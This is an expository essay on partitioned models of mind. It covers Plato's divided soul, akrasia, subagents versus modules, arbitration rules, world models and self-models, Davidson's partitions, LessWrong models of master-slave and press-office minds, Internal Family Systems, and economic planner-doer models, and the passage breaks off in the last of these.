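# Partitioned Models of Mind: Internal Conflict, World Models and Self-Models

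## What it means to divide a mind into parts

A partitioned model of mind describes one mind as two or more interacting components. Plato held that the soul has three parts, usually translated as reason, spirit and appetite, and he argued for this from inner conflict. In his example, Leontius is disgusted by a pile of corpses but also wants to look at them, and he finally looks while shouting at his own eyes. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and designers of artificial agents have since proposed many other partitions. They use them mostly to explain why people, and perhaps artificial systems, act against their own aims, and how one body or program arrives at a single action when several influences act on it at once.

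The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, thinks that whether Plato's argument works depends on what a self is. If a self emerges from mental processes, as a personality or a set of commitments does, then one person may well have several selves in conflict. If a self is whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible, the same conflict takes place within a single self.

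### One case, three descriptions

A person sits down to finish a report due on Friday. By noon she has opened a game on her phone four times, each time thinking she ought to be writing.

One description needs only a single agent with two desires. The report matters more to her overall, but its reward comes on Friday and the game's comes immediately, so at the moment of choosing she slightly prefers the game. Another description divides her into two subagents, one that aims to finish the report and one that aims to play, and the second prevailed four times. In a third description, her only goal is to finish the report, and no part of her aims to play, but the processes that serve her goal work badly together. She may predict that a game will take five minutes when it takes forty, or a practised habit may move her thumb before she has finished planning.

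All three accounts fit what she did that morning, so distinguishing them requires seeing how she responds when something changes. Suppose she sees a log of how long her past games lasted. If she played because she misjudged how long a game would take, she should now play less. If she contains a subagent with the goal of playing, the log should make little difference to how much she plays. Other interventions are less useful for telling the accounts apart. An earlier deadline would probably get her writing under any of the three. Deleting the game the night before could be one part of her acting against another, or a single agent guarding against a weak moment she foresees.

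Philosophers call her behaviour akrasia (from the Greek for lack of self-control), which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, they have mostly studied single actions of this kind rather than weakness as a character trait. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* presents the puzzle as a conflict between two claims. The first is that anyone who judges A better than B, believes herself free to do A, and tries to do one of them will try to do A. The second is that people sometimes judge A better, believe themselves free to do it, and still try to do B. A partitioned model can resolve the conflict by assigning the judgement to one component and the attempt to another. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* equates akrasia with disagreement among subagents,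 while Kaj Sotala's short reference entry on subagents says only that akrasia may involve such disagreement. The weaker claim is the better starting point, because the bad forecast and the hasty thumb would each produce the same four games.

### Dividing by goal and dividing by job

A subagent is a component with its own goal, preference or reward signal. A module is a component that does one job for the whole, such as prediction or face recognition, and has no goal of its own. The craving for the game is a candidate subagent, because it pushes towards an outcome whether or not the outcome suits the rest of the person. A component that builds and updates a picture of the world is a module, because its output is as useful for playing as for writing. A monolithic agent has one learner and one goal or reward for everything it does, though it may still contain modules.

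Modules can produce internal conflict without having rival goals. A mind is in internal conflict when it feels pulled towards incompatible actions or holds incompatible beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. What the viewer sees conflicts with what they believe, but nothing in the viewer has the goal of making the lines look different. Internal conflict alone is therefore not enough evidence that a mind contains several agents.

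Neither "module" nor "subagent" has a settled meaning in the literature. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine marks of a module. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that evolutionary psychologists require only a specific evolved function. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) uses "module" for learners that each have their own reward, which makes them subagents in the sense above. Sotala allows "subagent" to cover a passive set of beliefs that one system consults at some times and not others. But a set of beliefs without a goal is not enough to count as a subagent. If it were, anyone who thinks differently at work and at home would be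 two agents.

These theories represent goals in three technical forms: rewards, policies and utility functions. A reward is a number that a learner receives as it acts, and learning adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For the person with the report, reward might stand for the small lift of winning a round. A policy is the rule an agent follows to choose an action in its situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from what the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each possible action. "Bored at the desk, so open the game" is part of a policy. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It may be only an observer's summary of the agent's choices, because past reward can shape a policy without the agent storing a utility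 function anywhere.

If a mind has subagents, it needs an arbitration rule to turn their competing preferences into one action. This rule matters as much as the subagents. Suppose the person with the report has three options, and her two subagents value them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Action | Value for the report subagent | Value for the game subagent | Sum | Highest single value |
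|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Play | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer email | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If arbitration adds the values, the rule Dulberg and colleagues used, she answers email, which is neither subagent's favourite. If the strongest bid wins, she plays. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a more elaborate version of this second rule for the basal ganglia, a brain structure closely involved in selecting actions, where a successful bid also inhibits its rivals. A third possible rule is unanimity, under which she changes activity only if the change lowers the value for neither subagent. With these numbers, she carries on with whatever she was already doing.

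Under the first two rules, we cannot infer subagents from choices alone, because a monolithic agent whose utilities were the figures in the "sum" column, or those in the "highest single value" column, would make exactly the same choices. Under unanimity, however, the result depends on the starting point. The essay *Why Subagents?* gives the example of an eater who keeps pepperoni pizza when she has pepperoni and mushroom when she has mushroom. No utility function over toppings represents that preference, but a committee of two members, each with a veto, does. A defender of the single-agent model can fairly reply that the outcome should include the topping the eater started with, though this makes the utility function more complicated.

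### Models of the world and of oneself

"World model" is the least settled term of all. Zhu notes that researchers apply it to predictive models of an environment's dynamics, to video generators, to learned simulators, and to systems that generate observations and actions together, and that one can even regard a policy as containing a world model implicitly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six different research objects under the name:

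- models of how an environment responds to actions
- models that "imagine" the future in a compressed internal code
- predictors of future video
- interactive neural simulators
- representations that a system learns by predicting other representations
- engines that produce synthetic training data

The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of a world model. It recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of an action and so support decisions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but may be of no use for control. For example, a video generator can score well on a standard measure of video quality without taking any action as input.

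Zhu defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. From here on, this report uses a narrower definition: a world model is stored information that lets an agent predict what will follow from its actions. A model trained only on films of other people cooking does not qualify on its own, because its predictions average over whatever the cooks happened to do. The definition does not specify where the information is stored or in what form.

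Such information matters when the world changes. Model-based learners choose by predicting consequences, while model-free learners rely on values learned from past reward. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* includes simulations of both kinds of learner in mazes whose layout changes. When a barrier closed the learned route, the model-free learners tended to stay in the same region, and they often failed if the new path first led away from the goal. The model-based learners generally found better routes, but each change in layout made their model wrong, and they had to explore extensively before they could plan well again. Habit and planning are plausible counterparts in a person. Where they serve the same reward, they are modules, no matter how often they conflict.

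Having information about the world and having a separate component that holds it are two different things, and much confusion comes from running them together. Samuels finds a similar ambiguity in the long tradition of writing about mental faculties. For some authors a faculty was simply the power to do something; for others it was the structure on which the power depends. Zhu's account makes the point with a line of probability. Let *h* be what the agent has seen and done, *g* its task, *a* its next action and *o′* what it observes afterwards. Then

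p(*o′*, *a* | *h*, *g*) = π(*a* | *h*, *g*) × p(*o′* | *h*, *a*, *g*)

The left side is the probability of an action and its result together. On the right, π is the policy and the other factor is a world model, since it gives the result for each possible action. Although the equation separates these two factors, a machine need not. A single network that learns to predict whole sequences of observations and actions learns both factors at once, and the equation doesn't show where in the network either of them is.

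Among agents that run on language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text), Zhu describes some that consult a separate simulator before acting and others whose training builds world modelling into the policy itself. He also cites Fast-WAM, which learns to predict future video frames and actions together. It performs competitively even when it produces actions without predicting any frames, so at least some of the benefit of a world model may come during training rather than from simulation at the moment of choice.

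A self-model is a system's representation of its own states, abilities or likely behaviour. The person with the report has one if she expects to open the game again after lunch. She might have formed that expectation by counting the morning's lapses, which a colleague across the room could also do. Introspection requires a report about an inner state that the state itself causes, without inference from outside evidence. The statement "I am bored" is introspective if boredom produced it in this way, but not if she inferred her boredom from the phone in her hand. The statement can be true in either case, so accuracy alone does not establish introspection.

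Language models add one more candidate for a part: the persona, a stable character the model can take on, with its own style and apparent aims. (Roelofs uses the same word for any self that emerges from mental processes.) A persona is not automatically a subagent. One network may produce a cheerful assistant in one conversation and a cynical one in the next without the two ever competing over an action. Such personas are closer to Sotala's passive sets of beliefs. A persona's apparent aims become a goal in the relevant sense if they continue to steer what the system does when circumstances change.

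### The test a partition must pass

The oldest objection to dividing the mind is that it explains nothing. Samuels distinguishes two forms of this objection. Positing a faculty may only give an unknown cause a name, or it may redescribe what needs explaining, as when someone explains the capacity to reason by a faculty of reason. "She opened the game because her game subagent won" is open to both objections. Samuels thinks cognitive scientists are better placed to answer them than the old faculty psychologists were, because they can use computational theories to specify what function a component computes, by what procedure and over what representations.

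Dividing a mind into parts is justified if the division predicts something that a monolithic description does not, or if a system built that way works better. The prediction has to be made before the data are seen and with a comparable number of adjustable assumptions, because a flexible enough utility function or a large enough number of subagents can fit almost any record of choices after the fact. In the simulations of *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), agents with one subagent per bodily need coped better with changing environments than monolithic agents did. This is a good reason to build agents that way, but only an indirect reason to think that people are made that way.

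The test applies to three questions. The first is how much of a mind's conflict partitioned models capture. An answer would be a pattern of choices or failures that subagents predict and a single agent with imperfect modules does not. The second is whether an agent needs a separate component to build and update a world model. Answering this means first establishing whether competent action requires the information in a world model, then comparing agents that have the same information in different arrangements. The third is what either division does for self-modelling and reasoning in artificial systems. A useful test would compare a divided system with an undivided one of similar size and training to see which solves more problems or predicts its own behaviour more accurately.

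### What each kind of evidence can show

Informal argument, including the two-agent model of conscious and unconscious mind, can show that a partition is coherent and fits familiar experience. It rarely rules out a rival account, because its author usually picks the cases. Formal theory can rule out alternatives by proving, for example, that no single utility function yields some pattern of preference, or that any agent above a certain level of competence must carry information about its world. These results hold only under their assumptions, and proving that an agent carries the information does not prove that a component of the agent holds it.

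Experiments on people can test whether changing one supposed part of the mind alters behaviour as predicted. Brain recordings can help investigate whether the parts have distinct physical counterparts, although activity that accompanies a choice need not cause it. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces or see motion but remain otherwise cognitively normal, which is close to having a part removed. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on modularity treats such selective impairments as signs of functionally separable mechanisms. They are good evidence that the mind is divided by job, but have much less bearing on whether it is divided by goal, because losing face recognition does not suggest that the lost part had an aim.

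The designer of an artificial agent knows what its parts are and can change one while holding the rest fixed. This makes causes easier to establish than in a brain, but it is unclear how far findings from a simple simulated world generalise. Researchers who inspect trained networks instead look for parts that nobody designed. They may find that a network's internal activity encodes the state of a game board, but to establish that the network uses this information, they have to show that altering the encoding changes its next move. Tests of self-knowledge similarly need an independent measure of the inner state and a way to change that state without changing the outside evidence from which the system could have guessed it.

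## Informal models of a mind in conflict

### Plato's opposites

Plato's argument for a divided soul, in Book IV of the *Republic*, begins with the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same part of itself, in relation to the same object, at the same time. Socrates gives the example of a man who stands in one place while moving his hands and head. We should not call the man both still and moving, because one part of him is still while another moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* lays out the rest of the argument. Desiring to do something and being averse to it are opposites. A thirsty person may want to drink but, after some calculation, also want not to, and may hold back. The soul must therefore contain at least two subjects, one with the desire and one with the aversion, which Plato identifies as appetite and reason. Other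 conflicts reveal spirit, which cares about honour and recognition, responds to frustration with anger, and usually sides with reason.

The weak point in Plato's argument is the word "opposites". Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 that a man can desire to do something and also desire not to do it, though he cannot satisfy both desires. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, turn this into a dilemma. Moving and standing still are opposites in the sense that a simple object doing both would involve a contradiction. If "opposites" has that sense for desires too, the argument is valid, but Plato still has to show that two conflicting desires in a simple soul would produce a contradiction, and they don't seem to. If the word means only that the desires cannot both be satisfied, the principle does not apply to them, and the argument does not show that the soul has parts.

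Plato sometimes compares desire to being pushed and pulled, but taking the comparison literally does little to help defend his claim that a soul in conflict has parts. Barry and Nally imagine a body that stays still because one force pushes it and an equal force pulls it. The forces oppose each other without contradiction, and the body needs no parts. Barry and Nally instead repair the argument by appealing to dispositions. A soul tends, other things being equal, to do what it wants. They argue that other things are equal in a simple soul, so a simple soul that wanted both to drink and not to drink would drink and not drink. Since that is impossible, the soul in conflict is not simple. They think the most straightforward version of this argument has a fatal flaw, and they defend a more complicated one.

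Someone who believes in an undivided mind will probably still dispute that other things are equal. The wish not to drink seems to be the sort of thing that stops thirst from leading to drinking, and it can do so without belonging to a separate part of the mind. Plato's argument would also divide the soul into too many parts. A diner who wants more cake because it is delicious, but also wants no more because she is full, has two opposed appetites, so appetite itself would have to be split. Contrary desires alone are not evidence against a single agent who weighs them.

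### Causes that are not reasons

In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) agrees that ordinary conflict needs no special explanation. People often have good reasons both for and against doing something, which they weigh before deciding. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality", a 1982 essay reprinted in the book, he wants to explain the narrower case of akrasia in which the person acts on purpose.

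He adapts an example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realizes that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Everything he has done so far is reasonable, given what he believes and wants. Now suppose he judged on the tram that the time and trouble of going back outweighed the danger to walkers, but went back anyway.

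Two familiar explanations remove the puzzle by denying part of it. According to what Davidson calls the Plato Principle, nobody intentionally acts against what he knows to be best, so the man cannot really have made that judgement. According to the Medea Principle, an alien force overpowers the will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to murder her children. In that case, the man did not go back intentionally, and we could blame him only for failing to resist.

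In Davidson's account, the man has both the judgement and the intention. He also holds a second-order principle that he ought to do whatever he judges best. His desire to move the branch first counts as a reason for going back, but he finds that other reasons outweigh it. The desire then causes him to disregard the principle. It gives him a motive for doing so but is not a reason, because it is no argument against the principle. In a simpler case, a young man's wish for a well-turned calf causes him to believe that he has one, though the wish is not evidence for the belief.

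One person's wish can cause another person's belief without justifying it. If I want a bench to myself and tell you the paint is wet, my wish causes you to believe me, but it isn't evidence that the paint is wet. Davidson proposes that a single mind contains several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, each fairly coherent within itself. A state in one structure can then cause a state in another without being a reason for it. This division also makes it possible for someone to accept each of two contradictory propositions without accepting the contradiction, as long as the two are kept apart.

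These cases are rarer than everyday talk of weak will suggests. The woman who kept opening a game when she had a report to finish is one of them only if she judged that writing was better, thought she ought to follow that judgement, and chose to play anyway. Her case would not count if she opened the game because of a mistaken prediction or out of habit.

Philosophers disagree about whether even these cases need a partition. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson against John Heil's complaints that the divided mind is implausible once someone spells out the metaphor, and that other models explain irrationality without it. Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), argues that the partition seems inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, the view that a belief gets its content from its place in a wide network of other attitudes.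 If so, it is hard to see what the beliefs in an isolated structure would be about. Ota thinks that motivated irrationality explains the same cases more simply. Heil's complaint that the partition is unnecessary looks hard to answer. Davidson has shown that some mental causes are not reasons for their effects. Assigning the cause and the effect to different parts records that fact, but does not let us predict which wishes will distort which beliefs.

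Parts with their own beliefs and desires may also amount to little people, or homunculi. Davidson reports several versions of this worry. Sartre thought that responsibility would lose its point if intentions belonged to parts and not to people. Irving Thalberg pointed out that in Freud's stories a segment of the mind sometimes protects itself from its own thoughts. Another problem is regress. If a woman deceives herself because an inner deceiver tricks an inner dupe, we have to explain the deceiver's psychology, which is no easier than explaining the woman's.

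Scholars of Plato face the same question. *Are Plato's soul-parts psychological subjects?* contrasts a strong reading, on which the parts are psychological subjects much like ourselves, with a weak reading, on which they are aspects of ourselves, groups of mental states that tend to conflict. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that even appetite can work out means to its ends. Such a part could explain why people are so resourceful in pursuing things they disapprove of, but it would be close to a second person.

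Roelofs distinguishes the selves that emerge from mental processes (personas) from whatever underlies those processes (the substrate), which allows for internal conflict without little people inside the mind. If someone altered a worker's brain so that her memories at work had no connection with her memories outside it, as in the television series *Severance*, she might have two personas. Both would depend on the same working brain to form memories, so they could conflict while sharing one substrate. This avoids the regress because personas are products of thinking and are not used to explain how thinking happens. For the same reason, the distinction does not explain how the substrate produces one action when its personas disagree.

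### Dai's two agents

Some writers outside academic philosophy openly accept the idea of little people inside the mind and ask what they would explain. On the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, proposed a toy model of the mind with two agents, drawing largely on the economist Robin Hanson. Dai meant it as a test case for anyone hoping to extract a person's preferences and restate them in a well-defined, rational form.

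The "master" stands for the unconscious parts of the mind. It wants health, sex, status and power, which a fairly simple utility function could represent, but it has no direct control over what the person does. The "slave" stands for the conscious parts, which do all the acting and talking. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. The master can influence the slave by rewarding or punishing it with pleasure and pain, and by rewriting its goals. The slave normally notices neither. Certain things just feel good to it, and its interests sometimes change for no apparent reason. Dai imagines a number theorist whose master gave him a passion for mathematics as a route to status. One day he suddenly sees abstract mathematics as a waste of time and turns to politics and philanthropy, unaware that his master is still pursuing status and power.

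This arrangement reproduces several puzzling features of human preference. People want pleasure, but many would refuse to have a wire in the brain deliver it constantly. In the model, the master gives the slave an aversion to the wire because someone wired up this way has little chance of sex or status. People say they love mathematics for its own sake, and they are sincere, because the part that speaks knows nothing of the part that wants status. An idealist who gains power often drops the ideals that led him to seek it, and the model explains how he could have sincerely held them beforehand. It also accounts for the variety of human interests, from model trains to astronomy, since many interests can serve the same few goals.

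Dai states that the model ignores akrasia. This is hard to avoid because the slave controls every action and acts on whatever it currently values. The master can change those values but cannot make the slave act against them.

Readers objected to both ways the master is supposed to control the slave. One commenter argued that if the master could withhold pain whenever it was unhelpful, torture would not hurt. The same commenter thought a master in search of status would be unlikely to choose mathematics, since too few people win status that way, and suggested that a passion for it is more likely a side effect of a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever one's society encourages. Another reader reported giving up computer games once the master "realized" that they brought no real-world status, and was told that this was probably just the reader's own decision. The model would fit either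 outcome, since if the reader had kept playing, one could have said that the master was using the games to keep the slave content.

The commenter pjeby made the most thorough criticism. He argued that neither half is truly an agent and that Dai had drawn the line between them in the wrong place. In his view, the machinery of reinforcement belongs entirely to the master, while the slave is mostly an observer, abstract reasoner and spokesperson, like a graphics chip that draws pictures for a computer. The master cannot want anything in the abstract, because abstract thought is almost exclusively the slave's job. Others replied that Dai was posing a moral question about a simplified agent, not trying to describe people. Pjeby answered that this made things worse, because a model that replaces one human being with two homunculi is a bad basis for moral conclusions.

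Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, found it easier to think of a human being as a slave with no master. He wrote that natural selection has a single coherent purpose but no moral claim on us. The unconscious influences it left behind do affect us, he added, but they do not plan, and they make surprisingly little sense outside the environment where they evolved. Dai replied that he meant the master to be the unconscious mind, not evolution, and asked what else could be rewarding the slave and changing its interests in such an apparently purposeful way.

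Evidence could in principle settle whether a planning master or leftover influences shape people's interests. A master that plans should redirect people's interests when a new route to status opens up, even one that never existed in prehistory, and should drop an interest that no longer brings status. Leftover influences would keep producing the old interests whether or not they still brought status. Nobody in the discussion had such data.

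### Whose preferences count

Dai's main question was which preferences to extract from such an agent. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's goals are its real ones and the slave's are means to them. Any complicated mind has subroutines with assigned subgoals, and we don't usually count those among its true preferences. On the other hand, the slave is conscious and perhaps the master is not, which could mean that only the slave matters morally. The slave is also in charge from day to day, and it could overthrow the master, for instance by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master could delete the slave's altruism. But the slave's preferences keep changing, so what we extracted would depend on when we asked.

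The remaining answer is a compromise between the two, which Dai took to be Hanson's position, though he admitted he did not understand the reasoning behind it. A commenter tried to explain it. The slave suffers because it cannot predict changes in its own values, and the master reacts slowly and imprecisely. Both would be better off if the slave's values were closer to the master's, because they would need less adjusting. But a gap between professed and real values helps to win allies, so a person more at peace internally would have to be more honest with others, which would put them at some disadvantage. Dai asked whether the slave would still owe the master anything if it could take over completely. The commenter could hardly imagine such a takeover without a total redesign of the human mind, because neither half can function without the other.

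That reply seems to undermine the first two answers as well. If neither half can work alone, there may be no definite answer to what one of them would want by itself. A compromise at least applies to the whole person, but it requires a rule for weighing the two sides. Formal committee models of preference address this problem.

### Correcting beliefs while leaving values alone

People act on false beliefs, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. In the same discussion, one commenter suggested a way to work out what an agent wants if its world model is a well-defined "predictive module", a part that holds its probabilities for what will happen, given its experience so far. One could correct that module's predictions to match the truth, leave the rest of the agent unchanged, and see what the agent then tried to bring about.

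For an agent with the right structure, the proposal is easy to state. Let *h* be the agent's history, *a* an action, *o* an outcome and *U*(*o*) the agent's utility for that outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The probabilities *p* are its world model. Fixing the module to the truth means replacing *p* with the true probabilities and keeping *U* as it was.

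The separation has to exist inside the agent, because choices alone may not reveal it. Suppose Ann and Bea are each deciding whether to take an umbrella, and both count the nuisance of carrying it as a loss of 1.5. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent and counts getting wet as a loss of 10. Bea thinks it is 50 per cent and counts getting wet as a loss of 4. Each expects to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so both take one. If both then learn that the true chance is 30 per cent, Ann's expected loss rises to 3 and she still takes her umbrella, but Bea's falls to 1.2 and she leaves hers behind. In another essay in his collection, Davidson makes the general point that different utility functions can account for the same choices, given matching changes in the probabilities.

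The commenter who proposed the remedy also saw a limit to it. Some people's values depend so heavily on their delusions that removing the delusions would leave very little. The commenter gave the example of the man who wrote Time Cube, a website about his own theory of time. There may be no principled way to separate his values from his beliefs, and so no single correct account of what he would want if he knew better. Another objection was that an agent's probabilities may partly express how much it cares about different possible worlds. If so, correcting someone's probabilities would overwrite some of their values. Others thought that most people's values and beliefs are roughly separate, and that for some people the separation is clear enough to be useful. One participant thought it was a mistake to look for the separation in the person, and expected any precise version to come from the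 procedure for working out what a wiser version of that person would want.

The practical view seems right for most everyday cases. A man who takes the wrong train wants to reach his destination, and we can correct him without a theory of mind. The delusional case shows only that the separation can fail. Informal argument cannot settle whether a particular brain or machine has a part that could be set to the truth, because that depends on how it is built.

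### Alexander's press office

In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2010) revised Dai's model to include akrasia, mainly by giving the unconscious part control of action. In his model, the conscious part controls speech and works like a public relations agency. The unconscious wants sex, status and survival, which are awkward to admit to in polite society, and most people are terrible liars. It therefore walls off a small area of the mind, convinces that area that its goals are all admirable, and lets it do the talking. When the unconscious part acts, it tells the conscious part that the action was the conscious part's own. Alexander's evidence includes cases in which people invent plausible reasons for movements caused by brain stimulation.

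If that were everything, what people say would have no connection to what they do. Others would soon notice and stop trusting them, so the unconscious part has to produce some good behaviour. In Alexander's example, a man thinks the woman he loves would admire someone who cares about the rainforest. Roughly, he donates when *B* × Δ*p* > *c*, where *B* is the benefit to him of her believing he is principled, Δ*p* is how much a donation would raise the probability that she believes it, and *c* is the cost of the donation.

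The conscious part must also stay convinced, and it would notice if the man gave money only on dates. The unconscious part therefore makes occasional donations that nobody else sees, which Alexander calls self-signalling. In this model, akrasia is the unconscious part's refusal to pursue the conscious part's goals any further than it must to convince other people and the conscious part. Alexander does not claim that this explains every case of akrasia, and he treats separately the cases that come from steeply discounting the future or from the physical condition of the brain.

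As an example, he described recently crossing a street to avoid a beggar. This puzzled him, since either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't. On his model, once the beggar asked, he would have had to give money or weaken his belief that he was compassionate, and crossing the street let him keep both the money and the belief. He thought he was unlikely to do it again now that he had noticed this.

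Several commenters saw no puzzle. One said that beggars smell, and another, torekp, compared crossing the street to ignoring a telemarketer's call, arguing that it is rational to avoid awkward situations if they bother you. A single agent who dislikes refusing people would also cross the street, so the act does not favour Alexander's model. Alexander's remark that he noticed what he was doing suggests a better test. If he crossed to protect a belief about himself, seeing through the trick should stop it working, but if he crossed because refusing people is unpleasant, he should cross again next time.

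A commenter called cousin_it derived another prediction, that people should suffer less akrasia when making a good impression depends on reaching the goal and not just on being seen to work towards it. He wasn't sure that this was true in his own life. Alexander replied that he had been partly inspired by an AI research institute's complaint that many people volunteered to help but few finished the projects they were given. This pattern fits the model, but it could also occur if each volunteer were a single agent who underestimated the work involved.

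Other readers questioned the division itself. JanetK said that she had one mind and was aware of only some of its activity, and that being conflicted did not give her two. Torekp accepted separating conscious from unconscious processes but objected to giving the unconscious the coherence and cunning of a conscious planner. Tim Tyler thought that consciousness holds whatever a person needs to reflect on, and that public relations is one of many activities that go on there. Alexander took this to mean that people's stated reasons should normally be correct, whereas his own model predicts that people justify their actions after the fact. Tyler denied implying this, since he accepted that the brain has a public relations department. Psychohistorian compared the model to epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, and thought that evolution could have improved our lying far more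 simply than by producing consciousness. Alexander agreed that a more elegant model would be better but did not know of one that covered the same range of conflicts.

### Would a shared world model help?

Alexander admits two gaps in his account. First, he cannot predict when the conscious part will openly criticise the unconscious one, as when someone who is terrified of flying says that they know it is safe. He suggests that admitting to an unruly brain may be less embarrassing than appearing not to understand statistics. Second, he does not explain how the conscious part's conclusions reach the unconscious part. A plane passenger who sees a man shouting slogans and holding a device with a countdown timer needs language and conscious reasoning to recognise the danger, yet it is the unconscious part that makes the passenger's heart race.

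Pjeby denied there was a gap here. Alexander had already said that the unconscious part responds to sense perceptions, and those perceptions can be present, remembered or imagined. On this view, the passenger pictures the explosion and the picture frightens him. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes, described using his imagination in this way on purpose. When he was bored and sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a rival was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake. Minsky thought that evolution must have removed any direct control over such states, because a mind that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die.

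A shared world model would explain the passenger's fear in a similar way. Suppose the conscious and unconscious parts share one set of predictions. Once the conscious part works out that the device is a bomb, those predictions include an explosion, and the unconscious part can react to it as it would to any other prediction, without a special channel between the two.

But a shared world model makes the nervous flyer harder to understand, because her knowledge that crashes are rare should also enter the model and calm her. To explain her fear, vivid scenes would have to enter the model easily and percentages hardly at all. This could be tested, since imagining an uneventful flight in detail should then reduce her fear more than studying accident statistics. The rest of Alexander's theory also limits how much the two parts can share. If the conscious part could consult everything the unconscious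 part predicts, it would see why it was crossing the street. The two parts might share a model of planes and bombs, but they could not fully share a model of the person herself. A shared world model therefore fills the second gap only if access to it is unequal, and Alexander would still have to say which information reaches which part.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, instead divides the mind into a learned world model and an innate steering system. This divides it more by function than by competing goals. The innate system supplies the motivation, as Dai's master does, but it does not need to plan how to gain power, and conscious and unconscious thought could both use the learned model. The frightened passenger is hard to explain under this division too. Evolution could not have given anyone an innate fear of countdown timers, so the innate system must somehow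 detect danger from a model it did not build.

### More than two parts

One reader of Dai's post asked why the master should be a single unified module. Defenders of models with many parts would say that most inner conflicts are not between reason and emotion. When someone breaks a diet and calls herself useless, her self-criticism supports the diet but does not sound like calm reason. It may come from a fear of being unattractive, backed by sensible arguments against eating ice cream. If so, any part can use reasoning, and a model with one rational part and one emotional part misidentifies the two sides of the conflict.

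Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, describes the idea that a person is an agent as a leaky abstraction. Programmers use this term for a simplification that usually hides the details of a system but sometimes fails to. Many of the parts of the mind he describes come from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, a default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do, and "protectors" overrule it whenever it seems to be heading for something that was once catastrophic. Other subagents, which the therapy calls exiles, hold the painful memories and push for attention, while the protectors try to keep them out of awareness.

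Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with anyone. A protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he ends up with too many commitments, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that is not enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for letting people down. Each later protector solves a problem left by the one before it, and the combination may work tolerably well until his circumstances change. Eric can feel hopelessly irrational even though the protectors together do a fair job of avoiding the disagreements he learned to fear.

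Sotala's account includes a person's history, which the two-part models lack. Dai and Alexander describe what the unconscious wants in general, while Sotala tries to explain why a particular person gets stuck. He also expects people to be able to change when the mind as a whole thinks it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted protector objects, and they have some slack in their lives to try it. A habit should be especially stubborn when the person knows its benefits from experience but has only read about the case against it. For example, someone may have enjoyed a food every time they ate it but know about its harm only from a scientific study.

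The last of these predictions would also follow from a single agent that trusts its own experience more than reports. The existence of the protectors is harder to test, because someone can add another protector to explain whatever Eric does. A simpler explanation of his exhaustion is that he has agreed to do too much. Therapy could help distinguish the two explanations. If the exhaustion exists to excuse him, it should lift once he feels safe saying no, even before his workload has fallen, whereas if he is simply overworked, it should lift only when he has less to do.

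A commenter on the essay suggested studying dissociative identity disorder, in which a person appears to have several separate identities, because the subagents would be easy to observe and would communicate badly with one another. Sotala welcomed the idea and later discussed the disorder briefly. But even clear evidence of separate identities in those patients would not show that Eric's tiredness has a goal.

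## Mathematical models of a divided chooser

Dai describes a master and Alexander a press office, but neither specifies how strongly each part of the mind influences choices or exactly how those influences combine. Economists have tried to specify both by giving each part a utility function and stating the arbitration rule.

### Planners, doers and the cost of restraint

Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, traces this approach to the economists Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 model. It divides a person into a planner, who wants the most enjoyment over a lifetime, and a doer, who wants the most enjoyment now. Suppose someone has £100 to last two weeks, and spending £*x* in a week gives her √*x* units of enjoyment, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before. Her doer would spend everything in the first week, getting 10 units that week and none the next. Her planner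 would split the money evenly, getting about 7 units each week and about 14 in total. The planner and doer have the same tastes and disagree only because the doer ignores the second week.

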